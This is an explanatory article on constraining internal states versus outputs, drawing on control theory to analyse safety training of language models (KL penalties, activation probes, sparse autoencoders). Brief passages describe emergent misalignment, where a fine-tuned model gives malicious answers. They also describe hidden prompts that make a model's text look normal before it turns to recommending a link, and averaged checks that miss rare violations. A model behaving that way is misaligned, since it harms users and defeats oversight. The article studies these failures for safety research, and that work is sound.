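# Constraining internal states versus constraining outputs in training language models for safe behavior

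## What are the state and the output of a controlled system, and of a language model?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of every possible next fragment. Developers who train such a model to behave safely can set conditions on its outputs, meaning the probabilities and the text, or on the numbers that the network computes to produce them. For example, they can constrain the outputs by penalizing answers that stray far from those the model gave before this training, or constrain the internal numbers by penalizing patterns that accompany toxic text.

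Control theory, the mathematics of controlling machines such as furnaces and aircraft, has distinguished conditions on internal state from conditions on output since about 1960, when Rudolf Kálmán and others began to describe machines by their internal state as well as their inputs and outputs. One practical reason, according to *The State–Space Revolution in the Study of Complex Systems*, was that stability analysis of external behavior could not account for instabilities inside a machine, and feeding the output back to the input could not compensate for them. Engineers have therefore long asked whether a machine can behave well on the outside while something is wrong inside. Their terms can also be applied to language models, though some of the meaning is lost.

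### State, input and output in a heated house

Engineers write a system that moves in steps as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)),  y(k) = h(x(k)),

where k counts the steps. The input u is whatever someone applies from outside. The output y is what someone measures, as in IIT Kanpur's *Basics of Modern Control Systems*. The state x takes more care. Frazzoli (2011), in *State-space Models*, defines it as the information that one needs at a given moment, together with the inputs from then on, to predict the output at every later moment. The state sums up all of the past that still matters.

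For example, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a house in Brussels with floor heating and a heat pump that a controller adjusts every 15 minutes. The pump setting is the input and the room temperature is the main output. In the model that one of their controllers uses, the state consists of five temperatures: the room, the building's mass, the walls, the floor and the pump's condenser. Weather and the body heat of a family of five also affect the house. Engineers call such influences disturbances and add them to f.

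Two temperatures are enough for arithmetic. Let r be the room and s the floor, in degrees Celsius, on a day when it is 0 °C outside, and suppose that

r(k+1) = 0.8 r(k) + 0.15 s(k),
s(k+1) = 0.1 r(k) + 0.9 s(k) + u(k).

With the room at 21, the floor at 28 and a heating input of 0.7, both temperatures stay constant. If the room starts at 21 but the floor starts at 40, the wall thermometer still shows 21 at first, but one step later it shows 22.8. The two cases start with the same output but lead to different temperatures, so the room temperature alone is not the state.

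### Constraints on the state and on the output

A state constraint requires x(k) to stay in a set X at every step. An output constraint requires y(k) to stay in a set Y. Because y(k) = h(x(k)), every output constraint is also a state constraint, which requires x(k) to stay in the set of all x for which h(x) lies in Y.

Suppose the family wants the room between 20 and 24 degrees. In the plane of room and floor temperatures this allows an endless strip: the room must lie in the band, and the floor may have any temperature at all. If the floorboards warp above 29 degrees, the owner needs a state constraint that cuts the strip off there. The house with its room at 21 and its floor at 40 meets the output constraint and breaks the state constraint. (It will soon break the output constraint too, since even with the heating off the room passes 24 at the third step. Which constraints some input can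 keep forever is the subject of invariant sets, in the next section.)

An output constraint is usually looser than a state constraint, but not always. For example, holding the room between 20.9 and 21.1 degrees excludes many states that a generous limit on both temperatures would allow. However, an output constraint cannot limit, at a given moment, anything that the measurement leaves out.

Engineers can constrain both the state and the output of a battery as it charges. *Real-Time Optimal Lithium-Ion Battery Charging Based on Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Tian, Fang and Wang, 2020) uses a model in which the current is the input and the voltage at the terminals is the natural output. The state is a pair of internal voltages, one for the surface of an electrode and one for its bulk. The method limits the terminal voltage, as chargers commonly do. It also limits the gap between the two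 internal voltages, because a large gap corresponds to steep differences in lithium concentration, which build up stress and wear the battery out. This second limit tightens as the battery fills. To set up the computation, the paper lists these internal quantities as outputs alongside the terminal voltage. The line between state and output therefore depends partly on what the engineer chooses to count as a measurement, which also matters for language models.

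### Observability

A system is observable if the record of inputs and outputs determines its state. In the small house it does. The first equation gives

s(k) = (r(k+1) − 0.8 r(k)) / 0.15,

so readings of 21 and then 22.8 imply a floor at (22.8 − 16.8)/0.15 = 40 degrees. If the coefficient 0.15 were zero, so that the floor never warmed the room, no number of readings would reveal it.

A linear system can be tested for observability using the matrices in its equations, which without the input are x(k+1) = Ax(k) and y(k) = Cx(k). The test stacks the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on, with one block per state coordinate. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, shows that the system is observable exactly when the rank of this stack equals the number of coordinates, and that a state that stays hidden for that many steps stays hidden forever. For the house, the rows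 are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.15), which are independent, so the house is observable. The book's example is a particle that oscillates while an observer records only its position. Two readings are usually enough to find the velocity. But if the readings are exactly half a period apart, each position is the previous one with its sign reversed, whatever the velocity, which therefore stays unknown.

Observability makes it possible to infer a system's hidden state, but doesn't limit that state. An observable floor can still overheat, and the owner can only work out that it did, in this case one step late. In practice, engineers build this inference into the controller. One of the controllers that Liebeskind and colleagues tested uses a filter to estimate the hidden temperatures from the room thermometer and the heat that the condenser delivers.

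### How a language model computes

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it and adds something to it. The running vector is the residual stream. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write the step from layer k to layer k+1 as

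z′ = z(k) + Attn(Norm(z(k))),
z(k+1) = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′)).

Norm rescales the vector. Attn (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. An activation is any intermediate vector the network computes, including the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With a vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. These steps discard much of the information in the vector. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same probabilities, and many different sets of probabilities can lead to the same token.

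The functions inside each layer depend on weights, numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed while the model runs. Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it by continuing training on a smaller set of examples, or on scores for its answers, to teach it a task or a way of responding. Each training step computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

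During fine-tuning, developers often keep a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model, and penalize the new model for moving away from it. They usually use a KL penalty, which is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL penalty is an output-level regularizer because developers compute it only from token probabilities or sampled text. By contrast, an activation-level constraint is a training term or an intervention that acts on the activations.

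To act on activations usefully, we need to know what they represent. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from them. In *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024) trained toxicity probes on 30,000 online comments, half labelled toxic and half harmless by people. They ran each comment through a model, took the activation vector at the last token, and fitted one linear classifier per layer. Each probe computes a probability that the text is toxic, and the forbidden region consists of all vectors for which this probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

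A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite an activation vector as a sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where the directions d come from a large learned dictionary. Only a few of the coefficients a, called latents, are nonzero for any one token. Researchers look at the texts on which a latent is active and try to name what it represents, with mixed success.

Much of the interest in these tools comes from emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task. In the standard example, researchers fine-tune a model to write code with security holes, and it then gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. A developer who checked only the code would miss this. Proponents of activation-level constraints hope that such a change is detectable in the model's activations before anyone thinks of a question that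 reveals it.

### Two ways to map one onto the other

While the model runs, it is natural to treat its activations as the state and its text as the output. Skifstad and colleagues do this explicitly, with layers as time steps. The input is a steering vector u(k) that an operator adds to the residual stream after each layer, so the state follows z(k+1) = φₖ(z(k)) + u(k), where φₖ is everything layer k does. They intervene only at the final token, so their state is a single vector. Strictly, the state at a given layer also includes the vectors at all earlier positions, because attention uses them.

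Other papers define the state and output differently. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) treats the sequence of tokens as the state and the tokens that a user inserts as the input. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) also takes the window of recent tokens as the state, and treats the activations as an output from which a further step selects the next word. Treating the text as the state fits Frazzoli's definition. Between one token and the next, the model can continue from the text so far alone, because it can recompute every activation from the text and the weights. Activations qualify as the state within a single pass through the layers, which is where safety interventions and training terms act on them.

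The choice affects what it means for a model to be observable, that is, for an outsider to be able to recover its state from its output. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary models are observable, which is unsurprising when the state is text that the outsider can read. The result fails once part of the prompt is hidden. They ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, both now old models, with 100 different one-token hidden prompts, always picking the most likely next token. For GPT-2, more than 30% of the hidden prompts led to the same visible text over as many as 100 tokens, although the activations differed. For LLaMA-2-7B, the figure was about 20%. They also built hidden prompts that make the model's text match its normal text for a while and then depart from it, in one case to recommend a link. So a user who sees only text cannot in general work out what happened inside the model. A developer with the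 weights and the complete prompt can compute every activation exactly, but has difficulty knowing what the activations mean.

For training, a second mapping fits better. Here the weights θ are the state and the gradient update is the input:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + u(k),  with u(k) = −η∇L(θ(k)),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η a small step size. (Many training methods also keep running averages of past gradients, and these belong to the state too.) Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe training on human feedback in a similar way, as a loop with the model as the system, the feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller. Their sketch leaves the state unnamed. The definition points to the weights, since they carry everything that earlier training left behind.

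Under this mapping, activations and text are both measurements that a developer takes by running the model on a set of prompts. Relative to the weights, a constraint on activations is therefore another output constraint. It covers a richer output, but it still can't constrain weights that don't affect the measurements on those prompts. For example, take a network with three weights, a, b and c, that turns inputs v and w into b·a·v + c·w, with a·v as its one internal activation. Suppose that v = 1 and w = 0 in all the training data. Requiring the output to equal 6 allows infinitely many pairs of a and b, such as a = 2 and b = 3, or a = 1 and b = 6. Also requiring the activation to equal 2 leaves only the first pair. But c affects neither measurement, so training leaves it free to take any value, and it will affect the output whenever w is not zero.

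Below, "state" on its own means the activations of a running model. We use this mapping to ask what a constraint restricts, how an intervention works and what a developer can certify about text. We use the second mapping to ask whether a model can still learn its task and whether a constraint survives further training, and there we always specify that the state is the weights.

### Where the comparison is weak

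The house's equations fit on two lines, and engineers can derive its behavior from them. A developer also has the exact equations of a transformer, but they contain billions of weights and have no simple form that would allow the same derivations. However, Skifstad and colleagues found that, within a given layer, a small change to the activations has much the same linear effect across the activations the model actually reaches, so they could use standard linear methods for steering. This is an approximation around typical activations, and training pressure may well push a model away from them.

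The safe set is also harder to define for a language model. We can tell that 15 degrees is too cold without a classifier, but Cheng and colleagues define their forbidden region with a probe trained on labelled comments. Their method keeps activations out of that region at every layer while the model generates text. Any guarantee it gives about toxicity, including a certificate, is therefore limited to what the probe has learned.

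The third weakness is that people in machine learning use the word "constraint" for three different requirements. A penalty adds w times the violation to the objective being minimized, so the optimizer can accept some violation if that lowers the rest of the objective enough. An average constraint caps the expected violation over many cases. A hard constraint requires zero violation in every case and at every step. For learning agents, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) formulates the average constraint as keeping the expected discounted sum of costs below a budget d, and the hard constraint as keeping the cost of every transition below a limit.

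A one-variable problem shows how much these differ. Suppose the task loss is (x − 3)², which is lowest at x = 3, and safety requires x ≤ 1.

- With a penalty of w times the overshoot, the best choice is x = 3 − w/2 until w reaches 4. From there on it is exactly 1, the same answer that the hard constraint gives.
- With a penalty of w times the squared overshoot, the best choice is (3 + w)/(1 + w), which is 1.4 at w = 4 and 1.02 at w = 100. No finite weight brings it to 1. A KL penalty resembles this case, because it is almost flat near the reference model.
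- With an average constraint, suppose that an equally common second situation favors x = −1. The mean of 3 and −1 is 1, so the constraint holds, and x stays at 3 in the first situation as if there were no constraint.

The cancellation in the last case is a known problem. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) notes that a learner can alternate between going over and staying under its safety budget and still show a total violation of zero. One remedy is to count only the amounts over budget. Even then, an average can look small because the bad cases are rare.

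*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that a controller with hard constraints can reach a point where no plan satisfies them, which leaves it with no input to apply. Engineers avoid this by turning the constraints into penalties. Liebeskind and colleagues measured the effect of this choice in their house. They compared a planner, which uses a model of the building to look a day ahead, with a learner that improves by trial and error. The table gives energy per square meter of floor and violation in degree-hours outside the comfort band, averaged over three two-week test periods.

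| Controller | How it treats the comfort band | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | penalty, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Planner | hard constraint | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| Learner | penalty, w = 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| Learner | average constraint, none allowed | 2.81 | 7.5 |

At the smallest weights, the optimal plan was to leave the heating off and let the house go cold, which produced a violation of 2,390 degree-hours. No controller always kept the room within the temperature band, not even the one with the hard constraint. Zero violation was impossible because a test period could start with the room outside the band, and the house has no cooling. The "hard" planner used a penalty with a weight of 1,000. The average-constrained learner raises its own weight for as long as any violation remains, and in every run the weight reached the experimenters' ceiling of 100.

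Constraints also differ in when they have to hold. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that aim for safety once learning has converged from methods that also keep every intermediate version of the agent safe. The second goal is much stricter and generally requires prior knowledge of the environment or very cautious exploration. The first may be enough for a language model that nobody uses until training ends, provided that training does not resume. But developers often fine-tune a released model again, and the loss then no longer includes the earlier penalty.

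Most training methods that the language model literature calls constraints are penalties averaged over a batch of prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 leads to a violation of 50 and the rest lead to none, the average is 0.05, the same as if every prompt had led to a violation of 0.05, which is too small to notice.

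## When can a constraint be kept, and can a safe output hide a failing state?

Sometimes no controller can meet a hard constraint, as with the house whose floor starts at 40 degrees. Even when a controller can keep the output within its limits, the inputs required may make the rest of the state diverge. Engineers have worked out when each problem occurs, and systems with two or three variables are enough to show why.

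### Sets that a system can stay in

Nagumo's theorem, from 1942, gives the condition under which a system that starts in a safe state stays safe. Here the system has no inputs, its state x changes continuously at the rate dx/dt = f(x), and a state is safe if some function h(x) is zero or more. *State Feedback Controllers with Operational Constraints* (Lavretsky, 2025) states the condition only for the boundary, where h = 0. The velocity there has to point into the safe set or along its edge, so that dh/dt ≥ 0. States further inside need no condition, because a continuous path can't leave the set without crossing the boundary.

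A system that moves in steps can jump over the boundary, so the condition has to cover every state in the set. A controlled invariant set is a set of states in which allowed inputs can keep the system forever. Saoud and Arcak (2023) give a one-step test for such sets in *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*. A set K within the limits passes if, from each state in K, some allowed input keeps the next state in K. One step is enough because the same argument then applies to the next state. The union of such sets also passes, so there is a single largest one, and it contains every state from which a controller can keep the constraint forever.

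The largest controlled invariant set can be much smaller than the set of states the limits allow. Trégouët and Kreiss (2024), in *Input redundancy under input and state constraints*, give the example dx/dt = x + u, where both x and u must lie between 0 and 1. Any positive x grows by itself, and the input can only add to that growth, so a controller can keep the state within the limits only if x starts at 0 and the input stays off.

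In the house, the heating cannot be negative and all the coefficients are positive, so extra heat never lowers a later temperature. Saoud and Arcak call such systems monotone. If any heating plan keeps the room below 24 degrees, leaving the heating off does too, so we only need to check that plan. With the room at 21 degrees, it works if the floor is no warmer than 37.2 degrees. At that floor temperature, the room peaks just under 24 degrees five steps later.

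### A steady output above a growing state

Consider a system with two state variables:

x1(k+1) = x2(k) + u(k),
x2(k+1) = 0.5 x2(k) − u(k),
y(k) = x1(k).

The system is stable with the input off, because x2 halves at every step and x1 follows it toward zero. A controller that has to hold the output at exactly zero must choose u(k) = −x2(k), which turns the second equation into x2(k+1) = 1.5 x2(k). The input that cancels the effect of x2 on the output also makes x2 grow. Starting from 0.3, x2 reaches almost 1,000 after 20 steps while the output stays at zero.

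A more realistic requirement is |y| ≤ 0.1 with a limited input, |u| ≤ 1. Let w = x2 + u be the next output. Then x2(k+1) = 1.5 x2(k) − w. When x2 is positive, the controller keeps the next x2 smallest by letting the output rise to its limit, w = 0.1. At x2 = 0.2 this balances the growth, since 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. Above 0.2, x2 grows for any output within the limit. The same holds for negative values with the signs reversed, so a controller can keep the constraint forever only if |x2| ≤ 0.2.

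The table follows the best possible inputs from x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.3.

| Step | x2 | Input | Output at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | −0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.350 | −0.250 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.425 | −0.325 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.538 | −0.438 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.706 | −0.606 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.959 | −0.859 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 1.339 | −1.000 | 0.339 |

The output stays within its limit through step 6 but must violate it at step 7. Anyone who tested this controller for six steps by checking only its output would find nothing wrong.

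We can reach the same result by working backwards. The output can stay in bounds for one more step if |x2| ≤ 1.1, for two steps if |x2| ≤ 0.8, for three if |x2| ≤ 0.6, for six if |x2| ≤ 0.319 and for seven if |x2| ≤ 0.279. The limit on |x2| approaches 0.2 but never reaches it. Engineers often compute controlled invariant sets this way. They start with all the states within the limits, remove those from which every input leads out of the set, and repeat until the set stops changing or changes very little.

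Delaying the violation also makes it worse. If the controller switches its input off at the start, the output is 0.3, then 0.15, and stays within bounds from then on. If it waits until step 6, the output jumps to 1.34.

The violation at step 7 happens only because the input has a limit. With unlimited input, the controller could keep |y| ≤ 0.1 forever from any starting state, and x2 would grow without bound. In this system, the input limit eventually makes the internal failure visible in the output.

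Someone who recorded the inputs as well would notice much earlier. The system is observable, since x2(k) = y(k+1) − u(k), and the inputs in the table grow along with x2. But suppose that the system has a third variable,

x3(k+1) = 1.5 x3(k),

which affects neither x1 nor x2. From a start at 0.001 it passes 1 at step 18. No record of inputs and outputs can reveal it, and no input can slow it down. The output constraint is as easy to keep as before, whereas a limit on x3 can hold forever only if x3 starts at exactly zero.

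### When bounded outputs imply a bounded state

In 1991 Gilbert and Tan studied the maximal output admissible set, which contains every starting state from which the output stays within its limits forever. It applies to systems with no free input, including those whose controller is already fixed. For the two-variable system with the input off, the limit at step 0 requires |x1| ≤ 0.1. Because x1(1) = x2(0), the limit at step 1 requires |x2| ≤ 0.1. Later outputs are a half, a quarter and so on of the output at step 1, so they add no conditions. Choosing the input well doubles the bound on |x2| to 0.2.

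This set is bounded and can be described by a finite number of inequalities when the system is stable and observable and the output limits form a bounded region around zero (Ossareh and Kolmanovsky, 2023, *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems*). Observability makes the set bounded because, in a system with n state variables, n successive outputs determine the state, so limits on those outputs also limit the state. Stability makes the description finite because every path from a bounded set shrinks toward zero, so after some number of steps the output can no longer reach its limits.

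That number is not known in advance. Engineers usually add the inequalities for one more step at a time and solve small optimization problems to check whether the new inequalities exclude anything more. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky derive upper bounds on the number, which make this search unnecessary. Systems that settle slowly tend to need more steps.

So for an observable system without a free input, an output constraint that holds forever also limits the state. The two-variable example is observable before feedback is applied, but its state can still grow without bound because the controller uses the input to cancel x2's effect on the output. With u = −x2, the equations become x1(k+1) = 0 and x2(k+1) = 1.5 x2(k), so the system is no longer observable from the output alone.

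### Relative degree and zero dynamics

Whether a controller can do this depends partly on how directly the input acts on the output. The relative degree is the number of steps an input takes to affect the constrained quantity. In continuous time, it is the number of times that quantity must be differentiated before the input appears. The two-variable system has relative degree one. In the house, heating changes the floor temperature at the next step and the room temperature one step later, so the room temperature has relative degree two.

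In a system with n state variables and relative degree r, holding the output constant fixes r of the variables and leaves n − r free to move. In the house, no variables are left free. When the room stays at exactly 21 degrees, the first equation becomes 21 = 0.8 × 21 + 0.15 s, so the floor must stay at 28 degrees. An owner who holds the room temperature steady therefore controls the floor temperature too, without measuring it.

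Holding the output at zero leaves one of the system's two variables unconstrained. Engineers call the remaining motion the zero dynamics, which here is x2(k+1) = 1.5 x2(k). The system is minimum phase if the zero dynamics settle to a stable equilibrium, and nonminimum phase otherwise.

Nonminimum phase systems often respond in the wrong direction at first. If we apply a constant input of 1 to the two-variable system at rest, the output goes to 1, then 0, −0.5 and −0.75, and approaches −1. A controller that corrects every deviation immediately applies an input whose long-run effect is in the wrong direction, and it then has to apply a larger one.

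### Barrier functions and what they leave out

Engineers often enforce constraints with a control barrier function, which turns the safe set into a rule for the input at each moment. Let h(x) ≥ 0 again mean safe. If the relative degree is one, the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. A safety filter takes the input that an ordinary controller requests and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the rule.

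If the relative degree is two, the input doesn't appear in dh/dt, so the engineer applies the rule twice. Suppose h is the distance from a car to a wall. The first rule, dh/dt ≥ −γ₁h, limits the speed to γ₁ times the distance, and the second limits how fast the car may approach that speed limit. With γ₁ = 2 per second, a car 10 meters away may drive at 20 meters per second. But to stay within the speed limit as it gets closer, it would have to brake at 40 meters per second squared, about four times what ordinary brakes can do. With γ₁ = 1, the car may drive at 10 meters per second and has to brake only a quarter as hard. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the input is strong enough to follow the rule.

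A barrier function concerns only h. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, study what happens to the rest of the state. Their first example is

dx1/dt = x2,  dx2/dt = u,  dx3/dt = 3x1 + x2 + a·x3,

where safety requires x1 ≥ 0. An ordinary feedback controller brings this system to rest both for a = −1 and for a = 1. They then add a standard safety filter, with the rule u ≥ −6x1 − 5x2. For a = −1 the system still comes to rest. For a = 1, x1 stays safe but x3 grows without bound. The controller without the filter had also kept x1 at zero or above. The filter overrode it because x1 was falling faster than the rule allows.

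The filter keeps both x1 and 2x1 + x2 at zero or above, so their sum, 3x1 + x2, can't be negative. This sum drives x3. If a = 1 and x3 is positive, x3 can come down only if the sum is negative for a while. That would require x1 to fall fast, which the filter prevents.

Choi and colleagues adapt the minimum phase condition to this situation. The classical condition concerns a controller that drives the output to zero, but a filter only has to keep it from going negative, so the output may settle at any safe value. Their version therefore asks whether the remaining variables can be stabilized using only a push that is never negative, namely the margin by which the input satisfies the rule. For linear systems with one input, they prove that this is possible exactly when the remaining variables are stable by themselves. For nonlinear systems they prove that the whole state can stay bounded in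 two cases:

- Some constant margin makes the remaining variables converge from every starting point, and h does not change too abruptly with the state.
- A margin that varies with the remaining variables makes them converge strongly enough, and the smallest γ is large enough.

These theorems establish that a suitable input exists, but not that a given filter will choose it, because a filter follows its ordinary controller. The second condition holds for a simulated cart that balances a pole, with drag on the cart, yet an ordinary filter let the cart drift away while keeping the pole within 60 degrees of upright. A controller designed to stabilize the cart as well failed with γ = 2 but succeeded with γ = 10. A large γ can require strong inputs, as with the car, and the theorems assume unlimited inputs.

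A second input can remove the problem. In the case a = 1, Choi and colleagues let another input act directly on x3, which allowed them to add a condition that stabilizes x3 while keeping x1 safe. They conclude that designers should address the internal variables together with the safety constraint, rather than assume those variables will remain stable on their own.

### Limits on every state

Limiting every state variable directly prevents any of them from growing unnoticed, provided a controller can meet all the limits. Meeting them all is harder than meeting one.

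A common method uses barrier Lyapunov functions. Rahimi Nohooji and Voos (2024), in *Progressive Barrier Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Constrained Control Systems*, define such a function as one that is positive away from the target, rises to infinity at the limit, and stays below some fixed value along the system's path. A standard example for the limit |z| < k is

V(z) = ½ ln(k²/(k² − z²)).

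With k = 1, V is 0.14 at z = 0.5, 0.83 at 0.9 and 1.96 at 0.99. If the controller keeps V from rising, z can never reach 1.

The method suits systems that form a chain, in which x2 drives x1, x3 drives x2, and the real input drives the last variable. The engineer first treats x2 as an input and works out the value α₁, an intermediate control signal, that would bring x1 to its target. The engineer then works out which x3 would bring x2 to α₁, and continues along the chain to the real input.

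Rahimi Nohooji and Voos give one design that limits only the output, x1, and another that limits every variable. The output-only design uses a barrier function for the error in x1 and squared errors for the other variables. Those variables still stay bounded, but the bound depends on where the system starts, and the engineer can't set it freely. The variables form a chain whose relative degree equals the number of variables, so the system has no zero dynamics that could hide a failure.

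The second design puts a barrier on the error of every variable. For x2, that error is x2 − α₁, but the limit is on x2 itself. If α₁ exceeds the limit, x2 must either exceed it too or fail to follow α₁. For example, let dx1/dt = x2 and dx2/dt = u, with |x1| < 1 and |x2| < 2. To return x1 to zero, the engineer might choose α₁ = −K·x1, where a larger K means a faster return. Since |x1| can be close to 1, |α₁| can be close to K, so K can be at most 2. With a limit only on x1, K could be 6.

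Wu, Wang and Ma (2023) make this an explicit feasibility condition in *Finite-Time Adaptive Fuzzy Tracking Control for Nonlinear State Constrained Pure-Feedback Systems*. The largest possible value of each intermediate signal must be smaller than the limit on the variable that has to follow it. They check the condition before the controller runs by searching for gains (the K values) that satisfy it over the whole operating range. In one simulation, the search found usable gains when the first variable had to follow a signal that swings between −2 and 2, with limits of 3.2 on that variable and 8 on the second. If the search finds none, the engineer has to loosen a limit or ask for a slower response.

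Rahimi Nohooji and Voos do not state this condition. Their proof that every variable stays within its limit relies on the intermediate signals being bounded, which isn't enough, because a bounded signal can still exceed the limit. Their result for the output alone does not have this gap.

### Limits that conflict

Constraints that are each feasible alone can still conflict with one another. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) shows when this can't happen for upper and lower limits on several outputs. The result requires a vector relative degree, which means that there are as many outputs as inputs, each output has its own relative degree, and the inputs can push each output independently of the others. The two barrier rules for one output then leave an interval of allowed pushes, whose width is proportional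 to the gap between the upper and lower limits. Because the outputs respond independently, some input keeps every push within its interval and so satisfies all the rules at once.

The example limits the height and tilt of a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has two inputs, total thrust and a turning moment. The condition holds as long as the tilt stays below 90 degrees, where thrust would no longer affect height. Limiting the horizontal position as well proved difficult, because tilt already takes up one of the two available outputs. The drone has six state variables, so the theorem cannot cover separate limits on all of them. Height and tilt each have relative degree two, which leaves the horizontal position and speed free. The theorem also assumes unlimited inputs.

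Input limits can create a conflict that no controller design can remove. *Feasibility of Simultaneous Input-Output Constraints for Tracking* (Yoon, Hussain and Annaswamy, 2026) proves this for a system of the form dx/dt = ax + u with a > 0. Holding x constant takes an input of magnitude a|x|. With a = 1, |u| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 2, the controller can hold x constant only when |x| ≤ 1. From x = 1.5, x reaches 2 after about 0.7 time units even with the strongest opposing input, u = −1.

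Yoon and colleagues' main result is a necessary and sufficient condition for a wider class of linear systems. In these systems, an existing controller follows a command, such as a pilot's, and a module called a governor changes the command when a limit is at risk. At each state, the limits on inputs and outputs become linear inequalities that the changed command has to satisfy. These inequalities have a common solution unless some of them add up to a contradiction, as "at least 3" and "at most 2" add up to 0 ≤ −1. Only a finite number of combinations need checking, and for each one they compute the worst value over a chosen set of states. The governor can guarantee that a system starting anywhere in the set stays there and satisfies all the limits if and only if none of these values is negative.

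They also prove that loosening the input limits by a large enough factor, and allowing large enough commands, always restores feasibility. Their design procedure first looks for settings that work with the original limits, and loosens those limits only if it finds none. Loosening helps if the input limit was a cautious choice, but not if it is the most that a motor can deliver.

The result assumes that the zero dynamics of the constrained outputs are stable, which excludes systems like the x1–x2 example. Even under this assumption, limits on inputs and outputs alone are often not enough. If a system has more than twice as many state variables as inputs, and its state can be determined from its inputs and outputs, the set of states within these limits is unbounded, and the governor cannot stop some paths from leaving it. Yoon and colleagues therefore add a bound on the internal variables,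 derived from robust invariance.

### How disturbances shrink the set

A set is robust controlled invariant if a controller can keep the system inside it under every disturbance within given bounds. In the one-step test, a single input must now keep the next state in the set for every possible disturbance. Saoud and Arcak note that a set that passes for one range of disturbances also passes if that range shrinks or the range of inputs grows.

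Add a disturbance d(k) to the second equation of the two-variable system, with |d| ≤ δ, so that

x2(k+1) = 1.5 x2(k) − w + d(k).

Suppose the controller must keep |x2| ≤ m. At the upper edge, with the best output w = 0.1 and the worst disturbance δ, the next value is 1.5m − 0.1 + δ. This must not exceed m, so m can be at most 0.2 − 2δ. A disturbance of 0.05 halves the maximum m from 0.2 to 0.1. The maximum falls by twice the disturbance because the system amplifies whatever the controller fails to remove.

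The range disappears abruptly once δ exceeds 1/15, or about 0.067. Above that value, the controller cannot guarantee the output limit forever from any state, although without the disturbance it could do so from a range of states. At δ = 0.07, for example, the formula still gives m = 0.06, but the disturbance alone can move x2 by 0.07 in either direction, so no input can guarantee that x2 stays inside the range.

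Constraining the output can also keep internal variables bounded if they are stable. Yoon and colleagues treat the rate at which the constrained output changes as a disturbance acting on the internal variables, and the barrier rules already limit this rate. An internal variable that follows dη/dt = −η + d with |d| ≤ 0.5 stays between −0.5 and 0.5 once it is there, without any control. If it follows dη/dt = η + d, even a tiny disturbance can make η grow, and the output limits do not stop it.

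## What does a regularizer on outputs restrict?

Developers have no fixed list of acceptable texts that could serve as a limit, as 20 to 24 degrees does for a room. They usually take the reference model as the standard instead. On a prompt x, the divergence that the KL penalty charges for is

D(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · ln(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)),

where π0 is the reference model, π is the model in training, and the sum runs over all possible answers y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference model picks equally between two answers and the trained model picks the first one 80% of the time, the divergence is about 0.19 nats.

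### The penalty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. It gives each answer a score r(x,y). The language model then learns to maximize

J(π) = average of r(x,y) − β·D(π‖π0),

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so the program estimates the divergence from samples. The current model writes an answer to a training prompt, and both the current model and the reference model compute the probability of each token in it. For each token, the program divides the current model's probability by the reference model's and takes the logarithm. It adds up these logarithms, multiplies the sum by β and subtracts the result from the reward. For example, if the three tokens of an answer are 1.2, 1 and 2 times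 as likely under the current model as under the reference model, the sum is ln 2.4, or about 0.88. With β = 0.1, the reward falls by about 0.09. Because the samples come from the current model, the penalty also covers new kinds of answers once the model writes them often enough to appear in a batch.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of this penalty, either kept β constant or adjusted it during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value.

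The best possible model under this objective has a simple form. Define

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

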